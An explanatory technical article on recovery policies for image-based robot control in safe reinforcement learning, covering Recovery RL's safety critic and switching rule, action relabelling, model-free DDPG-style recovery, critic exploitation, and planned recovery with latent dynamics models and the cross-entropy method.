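# Model-based and model-free recovery policies for image-based control

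## What a recovery policy does, and why camera images make it harder

In reinforcement learning, a robot improves at a task by trying actions and favouring the ones that earn reward. A recovery policy is a second controller that takes over when a serious mistake looks likely and steers the robot back to safety. The learning controller then resumes.

Suppose a robot arm must lift one block without toppling its neighbours, and sees the blocks only through cameras. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a real arm pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top, using two colour cameras and the pose of its own gripper as input. In *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026), the arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. An arm new to the task will probably reach straight for the block and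 knock the others down, and someone must then rebuild the stack before learning can continue. The recovery policy is meant to step in shortly before the blocks fall, for instance by backing the gripper away.

### The decision problem

Such a task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At each time step the robot is in a state s, takes an action a, collects a reward and moves to a next state s′. The probability of each next state depends only on s and a. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) adds a label c that is 1 if the state violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. In the paper's simulated block-lifting task, c becomes 1 when any block has tilted by at least 15 degrees, and the episode ends there. The robot should collect as much reward as it can while keeping the discounted probability of a future violation below a chosen limit.

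A yes/no label is deliberately crude because people can supply it more easily than a graded score for every near miss. A physical robot still needs a source for these labels. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a small network to detect collisions of a surgical robot from its motor currents and joint positions. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026), a method of the same family, uses force thresholds, keep-out regions and human annotations.

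Recovery RL trains separate networks for the task and for safety. The task policy proposes an action at every step and is trained only to maximize the task reward, while the recovery policy is trained only to reduce the risk of a violation. Training a single policy on the task reward minus a penalty for each violation would make these aims conflict within one network, because learning a task requires exploration and staying safe means exploring less.

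Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a limit on expected violations still permits rare catastrophes, and they instead require the probability of failure to be exactly zero. A small tolerance seems reasonable when failure means toppled blocks, but it may not be when a robot works near people. Even then, a recovery system learned from finite data cannot guarantee zero failures, as Shithil and Liu concede about their own system.

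Both the risk estimate and the recovery policy need examples of violations, preferably before the robot starts exploring. These come from transitions logged in advance, including deliberate violations. For block lifting, Thananjeyan and colleagues used a simple controller to guide the gripper towards the red target block and added random noise to the commands once it was close, which made toppling more likely. They logged 20,000 transitions, of which 363 contain violations. The data need not show the task succeeding. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) compares this approach with another tradition, which starts from successes. A robot that learns from successes maintains a conservative set of states from which it has already completed the task. It may explore outside that set, and gradually enlarge it, as long as it more or less keeps the ability to return.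 A robot that learns from failures maintains a much larger set, based on how probable a violation is, and stops exploring to recover when it reaches the set's boundary.

### The safety critic and the switching rule

To find that boundary the robot needs a number for how dangerous an action is. A safety critic is a network that estimates this number, the discounted probability of a future violation, from a state and an action. Its target is a Bellman equation, a recursion that ties the value now to the value one step later:

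Q(s,a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′,a′)]

Here γ is a discount factor for risk, separate from the one for task reward. It lies between 0 and 1. E is the average over the next state s′ and the action a′ that the robot will take there. If the current state is a violation, c is 1, the second term vanishes and Q is 1. Otherwise, c is 0 and Q is γ times its expected value at the next step. The factor (1 − c) ensures that only the first violation counts, which keeps Q between 0 and 1. If γ were 1, Q would be the probability that a violation ever happens.

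During training, the algorithm takes one logged transition at a time, computes the right-hand side with a slowly updated copy of the network, and moves Q(s,a) towards the result. States just before a violation get high values first, followed by the states that lead to them, so a single label affects the estimates for several earlier steps. Thananjeyan and colleagues train two such critics and use the higher estimate to be cautious. Shithil and Liu keep the same equation and add an output that indicates how well the data support the estimate.

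The next action a′ comes from the behaviour the robot actually runs, which is the task policy with the recovery policy ready to take over. Q therefore depends on how well the recovery policy works. It can be low even in a state where the task policy alone would knock the tower over, as long as the recovery policy would prevent the fall.

At each step, the task policy proposes an action a. The robot executes it if Q(s,a) is at most a risk threshold ε, and otherwise executes an action from the recovery policy. Because the critic scores the action together with the state, this switching rule can reject a bad grasp while the blocks are still standing safely, rather than only after they start to wobble.

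How early this rule reacts depends on γ and the threshold. If a violation is certain to happen at a given step and not before, Q is 1 at that step, γ one step earlier, and γ^k k steps earlier. Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ to 0.65 and the threshold to 0.1 for the model-free recovery policy in a simulated maze that the robot sees only through images. The last column below covers the less certain case, where a violation happens either at exactly step k or never.

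| Steps before the violation (k) | Value if certain (0.65^k) | Probability above which the recovery policy takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.27 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.18 | 56% |
| 5 | 0.12 | 86% |
| 6 | 0.08 | never |

The recovery policy therefore takes over no earlier than five steps before a violation, and that early only if the violation is nearly certain. The same calculation for the other settings in *Recovery RL* gives limits from two steps, for a maze with known coordinates, to eight, for block lifting beside a moving obstacle. For the real camera-guided robot, with γ at 0.55 and a threshold of 0.05, the limit is also five.

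A larger γ gives earlier warning. At 0.95, a threshold of 0.1 would give 44 steps of warning. But Thananjeyan and colleagues observed that a high γ spreads risk over so many states that safe and unsafe ones become hard to tell apart, so they tuned γ and the threshold for each task. Shithil and Liu instead set their threshold using 50 successful and 50 failed held-out runs, getting 0.44 for a block-plucking task and 0.65 for plugging in a USB connector.

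### What the task policy learns from an override

When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, the designer must choose which action to record for training the task policy. Suppose the task policy proposes closing the gripper on the block, but the recovery policy moves the gripper aside. The reward and next state that the robot observes then result from the sideways move. If the task policy learns from the transition as executed, it learns what moving aside does but not what follows from proposing to close the gripper in that state, so it may well keep proposing it.

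Recovery RL relabels the transition for the task policy by storing the proposed action with the outcome that the recovery action produced. The safety critic and the recovery policy still learn from the action the robot actually took. The task policy therefore learns as if the override were part of the environment. For example, it learns that closing the gripper in a place where the recovery policy steps in moves the gripper sideways and earns no reward. Without relabelling, the robot rarely succeeded at the block-lifting task. The Recovery RL project page shows the training process in a maze. Early in training, the task policy keeps heading for the walls and the recovery policy keeps turning it back, so the robot bounces to and fro. Late in training, the robot reaches the goal with hardly any overrides.

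Oh and colleagues give a theoretical justification for treating the override as part of the environment. They prove that a policy that is optimal in this filtered environment, and runs with the same filter afterwards, gets as much reward in the long run as the best safe policy. The result assumes a perfect filter, one that prevents every failure and intervenes only when an action would take the robot out of the largest region in which it can stay safe forever. A learned critic with a hand-tuned threshold falls short of this. In Recovery RL, the critic and the recovery policy also keep changing during training, so the task policy's environment changes too.

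It is less settled whether relabelling suits every learning algorithm. Recovery RL trains its task policy off-policy, so the policy can learn from transitions that another controller produced. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, accept relabelling for off-policy training but argue that it biases on-policy methods, which assume that the policy being trained generated its own data. *FAITH* (2026), however, trains its task policy on-policy from the policy's proposed actions and treats the filter as part of the environment. This seems sound if the filter stays fixed during data collection, since the task policy did generate the proposals.

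Other methods do not use relabelling. Shithil and Liu store the executed transition, and Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, train the task policy on the recovery action, in effect treating it as a correction. Both methods start with demonstrations of the task, either in the data or through a policy already trained on them, so the choice of which action to record probably matters less than it did in Recovery RL. However, Shithil and Liu report repeated switching between the two policies early in training, which is roughly what one would expect from a task policy that has not yet learned the consequences of the actions it proposes.

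### What camera images change

So far s has stood for the state, as if the robot knew it. In *Recovery RL*, the robot did not have to work from pixels in the simulated block-lifting task. The tasks that used camera images were the maze and obstacle avoidance on the surgical robot. Lifting blocks using camera images adds three difficulties.

Camera images don't show the whole state. One block can stand behind another, and some facts that matter for safety never appear in a colour image. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a learned safety controller had to lift the pan before the wax overheated. The controller failed in 85% of 20 trials with colour images alone, but lifted the pan every time when an infrared camera was added. A block's weight, or how firmly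 it sits, might be hidden in the same way.

Velocity is also missing from a single frame. A picture of a block leaning at ten degrees could show it settling back or tipping over. A critic that receives one image in place of s can still be trained with the Bellman equation, but at best it will average over all the situations that look alike. The common remedy is to supply more than one frame. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) give their networks two consecutive images and the measured position and velocity of the moving object.

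The remaining difficulty is that the labels don't show which parts of an image matter for safety. Each frame from the surgical robot has 48 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 9,216 numbers, and the network has to learn which of them matter from the violations in its data. There are 649 violations in 6,000 transitions for the surgical robot and 3,466 in 20,000 for the image maze. The block-lifting data, in which under 2% of transitions are violations, would give a network much less to learn from if its input were images.

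The usual way to make images manageable is to use an encoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector called the latent state. The critic and the policies can then work with this vector instead of the pixels. Mootz and colleagues use latent states of 192 numbers in one design and 20 in another. Training determines what each number represents, and the result depends on the training objective, which may be rebuilding the image, predicting the next latent state or predicting the violation label.

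The choice of what to train the encoder on can decide whether a safety system works, because two scenes with the same latent state get the same decision. Mootz and colleagues tested this with a ball that a planner pushes through a maze past a block. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same push is dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The block is plainly visible in the images, but an encoder trained for prediction left it out of the latent state, and the safety filter using that encoder classified both scenes the same way in all 600 pairs. With a separate encoder trained only on safety labels, the filter distinguished the two scenes in 86% of the pairs. This seems to be strong evidence for learning from the labels directly, but the second encoder had about 16,000 dangerous transitions to learn from and might have done much worse with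 363.

### Acting directly or predicting first

There are two ways to build a recovery policy from the offline data. Model-free recovery trains a network on the logged transitions to output a safe action directly, using the safety critic to guide training. Planned recovery first learns to predict how the latent state changes under each action, then searches at run time for the action sequence with the lowest risk according to the critic. Few of the 20,000 transitions contain a violation, but all of them include the next image, so the prediction model can learn from the whole dataset. If a prediction is wrong, though, the planner may choose an action that topples the tower.

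Published results disagree on whether, given the same logged data, it is better to learn the recovery action directly or to learn to predict and then plan. Thananjeyan and colleagues got better results from planning in block lifting, whereas Li and colleagues had fewer failures with a learned recovery policy than with a planner on four simulated pushing and ball-kicking tasks. However, the learned policy in the second comparison had 120 recovery demonstrations to imitate, which the planner did not use. Neither comparison required the robot to find the objects in raw camera images.

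## Model-free recovery: learning the safe action directly from images

Thananjeyan and colleagues train their model-free recovery policy with a method from DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), an algorithm that Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues introduced in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015).

### Training on the critic's output

Earlier algorithms computed a value for every possible action and picked the best, which works when there are only a few. Robot actions are continuous, and even allowing just three settings for each of an arm's seven joints would give 3^7 = 2,187 combinations. DDPG instead trains a second network, the actor, to output the action directly. The actor is deterministic, so it outputs a single action for each state rather than a probability distribution over actions.

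In Recovery RL the actor is the recovery policy π, with weights θ, and the best action is the one with the lowest risk. Training lowers Q(s,π(s)) by gradient descent, using the chain rule:

∇θ Q(s,π(s)) = ∇a Q(s,a) · ∇θ π(s), evaluated at a = π(s)

Here ∇a Q is the slope of the critic's output as the action changes, and ∇θ π describes how the action changes with the policy's weights. Suppose the gripper is next to a block and the policy outputs a 5 mm move to the right. If the critic's output would be lower for a 4 mm move, the update changes the policy's weights so that it outputs a slightly shorter move for that image. The critic's weights stay fixed during this update, and the violation labels affect the policy only through the critic.

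Thananjeyan and colleagues train the task policy with soft actor-critic, which favours some randomness in the actions. They chose the DDPG objective for the recovery policy because they did not want it to explore widely.

For camera tasks, the critic passes the image through three convolutional layers, which pick out local visual patterns, and combines the result with the action. A final sigmoid function keeps the critic's output between 0 and 1. The recovery policy has its own convolutional layers and outputs an action.

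Training starts with 10,000 steps on the offline data. Each step draws a batch of logged transitions, updates the critic with the Bellman equation, and then adjusts the policy to lower the current critic's output. Once the robot starts exploring, its new transitions are added to the offline data, and both networks are updated after every time step on a batch of 1,000 transitions. The pretraining seems to matter more than the online updates, because leaving out pretraining hurt block-lifting performance much more than leaving out the online updates did.

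At run time, choosing a recovery action takes one pass through the policy network, in addition to the critic check the robot already performs. A planner has to evaluate many candidate action sequences to choose one.

### Actions that the critic wrongly rates as safe

The critic only estimates the risk, but the policy's training uses those estimates as if they were exact. If every action in a state has a true risk of 0.3, the critic's estimates will scatter around that number. The errors may cancel out on average, but training moves the policy towards the action with the lowest estimate. Researchers call this exploiting the critic, because the policy is drawn to an action whose risk the critic has probably underestimated.

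This is the reason for training two critics and using the higher risk estimate. The two networks start from different random weights, so their errors differ somewhat, and an action counts as safe only if both outputs are low. If one critic outputs 0.05 for a sideways move and the other 0.4, the robot uses 0.4. When estimating rewards, algorithms use the lower of two estimates instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that underestimating a reward may slow learning, but overestimating it can pull the actor towards actions that only look good. A safety critic estimates risk rather than reward, so the dangerous error is to underestimate.

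Both critics learn from the same transitions, though, so they may well make the same mistake where data are missing. This is a particular problem for recovery. To collect offline data on the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues repeatedly steered the instrument towards the nearest obstacle, so most logged actions near an obstacle lead into it. The critic has to extrapolate to the actions that lead away, which are the ones a recovery policy needs. It may extrapolate correctly, since the data probably include moves in most directions somewhere in the workspace. If it doesn't, the error will remain at least until the robot tries the action.

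The same mechanism appears outside robot safety. In *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one way of following the critic's gradient found actions with even higher estimated values than those found by a rival method known for maximizing estimated value. These actions were also the least similar to those in the dataset, and they performed badly.

*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which the critic was never updated. Between training iterations 250 and 1,500, the critic's score for a language model's outputs rose from about 3 to over 80 on a log-odds scale, while their true success rate fell from 78% to 0%. Pretraining a better critic did not prevent this, and the critic had to keep learning from the actor's behaviour.

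Recovery RL's critic keeps learning in this way once the robot is exploring, but not during the 10,000 pretraining steps. Even online, the critic learns the result of a recovery action only when the robot executes one, which happens only after the critic rates the task policy's proposed action as unsafe. If the critic rates a dangerous action as safe, the robot executes it, and the recovery policy may have learned to prefer the same action.

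Keeping the policy close to a trusted starting policy could limit the damage. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) studies policies that start from a pretrained one and shift probability towards actions with high critic values. If β measures the strength of this shift and the critic's error is at most δ, the paper proves a bound on the resulting policy error that grows exponentially with βδ. A small β keeps the bound low, but then the policy improves little even when the critic is accurate. The DDPG-style policy has no trusted policy to stay close to and aims for the action with the lowest estimate, which roughly corresponds to an unlimited β. Another remedy is conservative offline learning, which makes the critic pessimistic about actions missing from the data.

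### When the critic gives no direction

The policy is trained using the slope of the critic's output, so an accurate critic can still guide it poorly. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) notes that, for critics in general, a small error in the Bellman equation does not guarantee a slope that improves the policy.

Yes/no labels make flat regions likely. When the outcome of an action is certain, Q depends only on the whole number of steps until the violation. Suppose any move of 2 to 10 mm to the right topples a block at the next step. All these moves have the same value, so a perfectly trained critic is flat across that range. A policy that outputs 6 mm gets no indication that it should move less, or move left.

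Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The problem with DDPG*, studied the equivalent problem with rare rewards. They used a trivial environment where an agent on a line earns a reward by taking a tiny step to the left. DDPG failed to learn this in about 1% of runs, even though random exploration kept finding the reward. In the failed runs, the policy had drifted to moving right everywhere, the critic had become flat around that action, and the policy had stopped changing. Supplying data from a perfect policy after 20,000 steps did not correct the policy.

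The analysis assumes that the same action always has the same result. On a real robot, a 2 mm move might topple the block only some of the time and a 3 mm move more often, so the critic's estimate would change gradually with the size of the move. The problem is probably milder on hardware than in a simulator for this reason.

The sigmoid can flatten the critic further because it multiplies the slope by Q(1 − Q), which is 0.25 when Q is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when Q is 0.01. This is harmless if the state is safe, but if the critic wrongly outputs 0.01 in a dangerous state, that state has very little influence on the policy's training.

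Gradient descent may also settle in a low point of the critic's output that is far from the lowest, because the output can have several separate low points when some ranges of actions are unsafe. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, show this for a pendulum task with restricted actions, using TD3, a successor to DDPG. To address it, they train several actors and execute whichever proposal the critic rates best, which needs only about three critic evaluations. This finds better actions if the critic is right, but a more thorough search will presumably also select actions that the critic mistakenly rates as good more often.

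### Learning to interpret images from violation labels

The convolutional layers have to learn what matters in an image from the same signal. The critic's layers are trained only to fit the Bellman targets, and the violation label is the only outside information in those targets. The policy's layers are trained using the critic's gradient, so they are one step further from the label.

For the surgical robot, about 11% of the offline transitions contain a violation, and the labels provide little signal for images taken well before a collision. With γ at 0.55, a collision that is certain to happen in five steps has a value of only 0.05.

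Learning from labels focuses the network on safety. In the ball maze of Mootz and colleagues, the encoder trained on labels was the one that kept the block's position. Lillicrap and colleagues found that DDPG learned as fast from 64-by-64-pixel images as from the true state in some simpler simulated tasks. But those agents could keep practising in simulation, whereas a recovery policy has to be useful before the robot has made many mistakes.

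### The surgical robot experiment

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the model-free policy on the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot whose cable-driven arms are delicate and somewhat imprecise. In each attempt, the robot started from one of two positions and had to bring the tip of its instrument to within 2 mm of a target without touching red 3D-printed obstacles. The policies received only a colour image from an overhead camera, reduced to 48 by 64 pixels. The researchers used the robot's own position readings to check whether it had reached the target.

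When collecting the 6,000 offline transitions, the researchers started equally often on the left and right sides of the workspace to reduce extrapolation errors.

The experiment compared Recovery RL with two other methods and ran each three times. One ignored the constraints. The other, Lagrangian relaxation, trained a single policy on the task reward minus a penalty based on the safety critic's output, and adjusted the penalty's weight during training. It had the same offline data and the same kind of pretrained critic as Recovery RL, so this comparison mainly tests whether a separate recovery policy uses the critic better than a penalty does.

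The measure was the number of successes divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to each to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL's ratio was about three times the next best method's, and it generally had more successes and fewer violations. The unconstrained method never made progress from the harder starting position. Recovery RL also did better in a second experiment, which used 10,000 offline transitions and required the robot to avoid an invisible zone in the middle of the workspace.

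In the surgical robot's obstacle task, the recovery policy was inactive at every recorded violation, so the critic had failed to detect the danger. Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that the critic's quality was the bottleneck. In the image maze, the recovery policy was already in control at about 72% of violations.

The settings show roughly how large the errors were. With γ at 0.55, an action certain to cause a collision at the next step has a value of 0.55, but the alarm stays off only if the critic outputs 0.05 or less. So just before each collision, the critic's output implied at most about a 9% chance of a collision at the next step. Some collisions may have been hard to foresee, because the cables do not always move the instrument exactly as commanded.

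These results provide little evidence about the quality of the recovery actions. No violation happened while the recovery policy was in control, which is encouraging, but if most alarms came in harmless situations, almost any action would have been good enough. The researchers did not run planned recovery on this robot. A planner triggered by the same critic would have been inactive at the same moments, so it could not have prevented these collisions by choosing better actions.

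Each algorithm was also run only three times. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how much such results vary on *CRAX*, a benchmark of eight simulated safety tasks. The 95% confidence interval was about ±40% of the mean with three runs and ±22% with five. A threefold difference is probably real despite that much uncertainty, but the true factor might not be three.

### Constrained learning from pixels

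Tomilin and colleagues also tested whether model-free methods can learn safe behavior from images. They trained one unconstrained algorithm and three that limit the expected total cost of violations, using 64-by-64-pixel images from a camera on the robot or outside it. In five of the eight tasks, none of the four learned a meaningful policy from images.

In the other three tasks, every method earned less reward with the on-board camera than with the robot's state and distance readings, and less still with the outside camera. Results also varied more between runs, and the methods were less able to stay within the cost limit, particularly with the outside camera. In the block-pushing task, no method learned to push the block using the outside camera, which is closer than the on-board camera to the overhead view in the surgical experiment.

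Each run in the main experiments lasted 500 million steps, so too little training is unlikely to fully explain the failures. The unconstrained algorithm failed in the same five tasks, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in learning any behaviour from pixels, not just safe behaviour. All the constrained methods train a single policy, so *CRAX* does not test whether a separate recovery policy would do better. It also doesn't include model-based methods. The surgical robot's task was simpler than most of these, with a fixed camera and two starting positions, which may be why a few thousand transitions were enough to make progress.

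### Replacing the critic as the training signal

Some newer recovery policies learn without minimizing a safety critic. In *RecoveryChaining* (Vats, Jha and colleagues, 2025), a physics simulator determines whether a recovery worked. The robot follows a sequence of hand-written controllers for steps such as picking up a box and placing it on a shelf. A hand-designed detector stops it when the forces on the gripper get too high or, on a cluttered shelf, when another object tips or turns too far. The recovery policy can then move the gripper in small steps or hand over to one of the controllers. If it hands over, the simulator runs the rest of the task, and the policy earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

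Using the simulated outcomes as the reward raised the success rate on the cluttered shelf from 38% to 57%. The success rate was only 43% when the reward came from a classifier trained on earlier runs to recognize states from which the controllers can succeed. On an empty shelf, the success rates were 51% without recovery, 83% with the simulated outcomes and 56% with the classifier. The classifier plays much the same role as a safety critic trained on offline data, so these results are fairly good evidence that a learned estimate can limit what a recovery policy learns.

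The policy, trained only in simulation, also succeeded in 14 of 15 trials on a physical arm. But this approach needs an accurate simulator of the task, and the policy's inputs were measurements such as object positions rather than images.

Human demonstrations are another substitute. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a recovery policy on camera images to imitate successful recoveries, each described by a short instruction such as "push the stuck ring down". In four tasks on real robots, adding recovery raised the average success rate from 77.5% to 87.5%. This is eight more successes in 80 trials, so chance may explain part of the gain. The policy mostly repairs a scene after something has gone wrong, for instance by standing a fallen tile upright, which is too late for fragile objects.

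Li and colleagues' method, FARL, prevents failures with a recovery policy that first learns by imitating demonstrations of escapes from near-failures. Offline reinforcement learning then refines the policy, with a limit on how much each update can change it. The recovery policy stays frozen while the task policy learns online. Li and colleagues froze it because they had little failure data, and found that this made exploration safer. Freezing prevents the policy from drifting towards new errors in a critic, but also from learning from kinds of failure that the demonstrations left out.

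In three tasks on a real arm, FARL reduced failures by 73% on average compared with the same learning algorithm without failure prevention. Collecting the demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes per task.

FARL is only partly model-free, because its alarm uses a world model. At each step, the model predicts in latent space how the task policy will behave over the next several steps, and the chance of a violation at each one. If the discounted sum of these chances is too high, the recovery policy takes over. Li and colleagues tested the alarm and the recovery policy by replacing them one at a time. The table gives the average number of episodes with a failure during a million steps of online training in simulation.

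| Task | FARL | With Recovery RL's critic as the alarm | With a planner as the recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck without leaving the workspace | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Kick a ball without leaving the field | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The model-based alarm did better than Recovery RL's critic in all four tasks, most clearly with the rolling ball, where the critic led to 92% more failures. In the vase task, the results varied too much between runs to support a conclusion. The best combination here was a model-based alarm with a model-free recovery policy, though only the model-free policy had demonstrations to imitate. It is unclear whether this would hold for raw images, since FARL's networks received object positions, which on the real robot came from a separate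 object detector.

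## Planned recovery: predicting in latent space and choosing the least risky plan

In planned recovery, the robot uses a learned dynamics model to search for the action sequence with the lowest predicted risk, rather than getting recovery actions directly from a network. Thananjeyan and colleagues built one planner for tasks with known coordinates and another for camera images. They tested the image planner only in the simulated maze, where hitting a wall is a violation.

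### Learning to predict the next latent state

The image planner relies on a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress an image and rebuild it. For each number in the latent state, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². The latent state is a random sample from these normal distributions, and the other network, the decoder, turns the sample back into an image. The standard training loss has two parts:

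loss = error of the rebuilt image + KL(N(μ,σ²) ‖ N(0,1))

The image error trains the encoder to keep the information used to reconstruct the scene. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal distribution. Without this term, the encoder could shrink the variances to almost zero and scatter the images anywhere in latent space. The term discourages this, so neighbouring latent states tend to decode to similar images. This helps a planner because a slightly wrong prediction still corresponds to a roughly correct scene.

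The latent dynamics model is a small network with three hidden layers of 128 units. It predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Thananjeyan and colleagues took the design from *Goal-Aware Prediction* (Nair, Savarese and Finn, 2020) and, as in that paper, trained the encoder, decoder and dynamics model jointly. In the original version, the encoder compresses only the first image of a logged sequence. The dynamics model then predicts one latent state after another from the logged actions, and the decoder rebuilds the later images from these predictions. Training adjusts all three networks to reduce errors in the rebuilt images, so the encoder also learns to keep the information needed to predict later images.

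Nair and colleagues first trained their model to reconstruct the current image, then lengthened its predictions by one step every 50,000 training iterations. After about 300,000 iterations, the model was trained to predict at most roughly five steps ahead, although the planner used 15-step predictions.

In Recovery RL, the model trains for 50 passes through the offline data before the robot starts exploring, and the safety critic trains separately afterwards. During exploration, the model trains for five more passes at the end of each episode, so it can't learn from an unexpected outcome until the episode is over, whereas the model-free recovery policy updates after every time step.

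Some newer models have no decoder. The model in *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026) learns only to predict future latent states. With this objective alone, it could make every prediction correct by giving every image the same latent state. An extra term in the loss prevents this collapse.

### Scoring a plan

A plan is a sequence of actions, and its score is the sum of the critic's outputs along the predicted path:

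L = E[ Σ Q(ŝ_{t+i}, a_{t+i}) ], summed over i from 0 to H

Here t is the current time step, ŝ_t is the current state, and each later ŝ is the state the dynamics model predicts from the previous state and action. The horizon H is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. E averages over any randomness in the predictions. A lower score is better. Because one violation raises the critic's output at several steps, the sum can exceed 1, so the score is not a probability.

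Looking further along the path can change the choice even if the critic is perfect. In the image maze, the planner's critic has a discount factor γ of 0.6. Suppose one action has a 40% chance of hitting a wall at the next step and is safe otherwise. Its critic value is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Another action leads into a dead end where a collision three steps later is unavoidable, with a value of 0.6³, or about 0.22. A model-free policy that minimizes the critic's output would prefer the dead end. Along that path, however, the critic's output rises from 0.22 to 0.36, 0.6 and finally 1, which adds up to 2.18. The risky retreat scores 0.24 plus an average of 0.4 at the next step, or 0.64, so the planner retreats. (These sums stop at the first collision.)

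Summing may also reduce the effect of the critic's errors. With a horizon of 10, the score contains 11 critic values, and if their errors were independent, their average would have about a third of the error of a single value. Errors in neighbouring states are probably similar, so the real benefit is smaller. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates better for an imperfect critic, but they did not test this separately.

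The planner's ten-step horizon seems long enough for the danger it has to handle. With γ at 0.6 and a risk threshold of 0.05, the critic's value exceeds the threshold at most five steps before a collision that is certain to happen. The last critic value also covers some of the danger beyond the horizon. But the sum gives the last prediction the same weight as the first, even though prediction errors usually grow with each step.

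Thananjeyan and colleagues do not say whether the critic scores latent states or decoded images during planning. They describe the critic for image tasks as a convolutional network that takes an image, which would require decoding every predicted latent state first. The critic, trained on real images, would then score reconstructed ones, which can be blurry. A critic that takes latent states as input avoids the decoding, and is the only option when the model has no decoder, but it can't detect a danger that the encoder has left out.

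### Searching for the best plan

The planner can't score every possible plan. In a maze where each action has two numbers, a plan of 11 actions has 22 continuous numbers. The simplest approach is to score many random plans and keep the best. Stanford's 2025 lecture *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* calls this "guess & check" and notes that it works poorly when plans have many dimensions.

Recovery RL uses the cross-entropy method, which improves its guesses over several rounds:

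1. Draw 400 candidate plans from a normal distribution over action sequences.
2. Predict the path for each candidate and add up the critic's outputs.
3. Keep the 40 candidates with the lowest scores, known as the elites.
4. Set the mean and variance of the distribution to those of the elites.
5. Repeat, for five rounds in total.

Suppose there is a block just to the right of the gripper. In the first round, the candidates move in all directions, and those that go right topple the block. The elites mostly go left, so most candidates in the next round do too, and later rounds settle how far and how fast to go.

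This search needs no gradient, so flat regions in the critic's output affect it less than they affect the model-free policy. The planner can still get stuck if all 400 candidates look equally dangerous, because the choice of elites is then arbitrary. It can also fail when there are two escape routes, because the average of a path to the left of an obstacle and a path to the right may run straight into it.

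Under model-predictive control (MPC), the robot executes only the first action of the plan, then takes a new image and plans again, so each new plan starts from an actual observation instead of an old prediction. In Recovery RL, the task policy resumes as soon as the critic accepts one of its proposals, and the robot discards the rest of the plan.

### What one recovery action costs

With a horizon of 10, scoring one candidate takes 10 one-step predictions. Choosing one recovery action takes 400 × 5 × 10 = 20,000 predictions, compared with a single pass through a model-free policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues say the search settings apply to all environments, but they say this when describing the planner for known coordinates. They list no other settings for images, so 20,000 is probably right for the image planner too.

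The table compares this with two other image-based planners that use the cross-entropy method, one by Nair and colleagues and one from *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026). In the 2026 planner, each step of the plan is a block of five actions, and the count assumes one prediction per block.

| Planner | Candidates | Elites | Rounds | Steps ahead | Predictions per plan | Actions before replanning | Predictions per action |
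|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL, image maze | 400 | 40 | 5 | 10 | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 |
| Nair and colleagues | 1,000 | 10 | 3 | 15 | 45,000 | 15 | 3,000 |
| *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* | 300 | 30 | 30 | 5 blocks | 45,000 | 5 | 9,000 |

Recovery RL uses the most computation per action because it replans after every one. The other two planners plan toward a goal image, where executing several actions without replanning may be acceptable, but this seems harder to justify when a block is about to fall.

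The planner can evaluate all 400 candidates in a round in parallel, so the robot waits for 50 successive batches rather than 20,000 successive predictions. This delay occurs only while the critic is rejecting the task policy's proposals, because the planner doesn't run otherwise.

The critic may need far more computation than the predictions. The 20,000 passes through the small dynamics network take on the order of a billion multiplications. If the critic reads 64-by-64-pixel images, the size Nair and colleagues used, its convolutional layers need about 23 million multiplications per image. Two critics evaluating 20,000 predicted images would then need nearly a trillion multiplications for one recovery action, not counting the decoder. For a robot that must react quickly, this is a strong practical reason to train the critic on latent states.

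### The planner for known coordinates

When the robot has the coordinates of the objects, Recovery RL plans with PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), a method by Chua and colleagues. PETS uses five dynamics networks. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state, so it can represent randomness, such as a block that only sometimes topples. The five networks' predictions also tend to differ where data are missing, which gives the planner some information about epistemic uncertainty.

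PETS predicts several paths for each candidate plan, using a single network for each path from start to finish. If four networks predict that the gripper will clear the block and one predicts a collision, the collision still raises the plan's average risk. The planner is therefore less likely to choose a plan that looks safe only because of one network's error. Predicting the extra paths takes more computation. In block lifting, where the horizon is 15, following one path per network would take 400 × 5 × 15 × 5 = 150,000 predictions per action.

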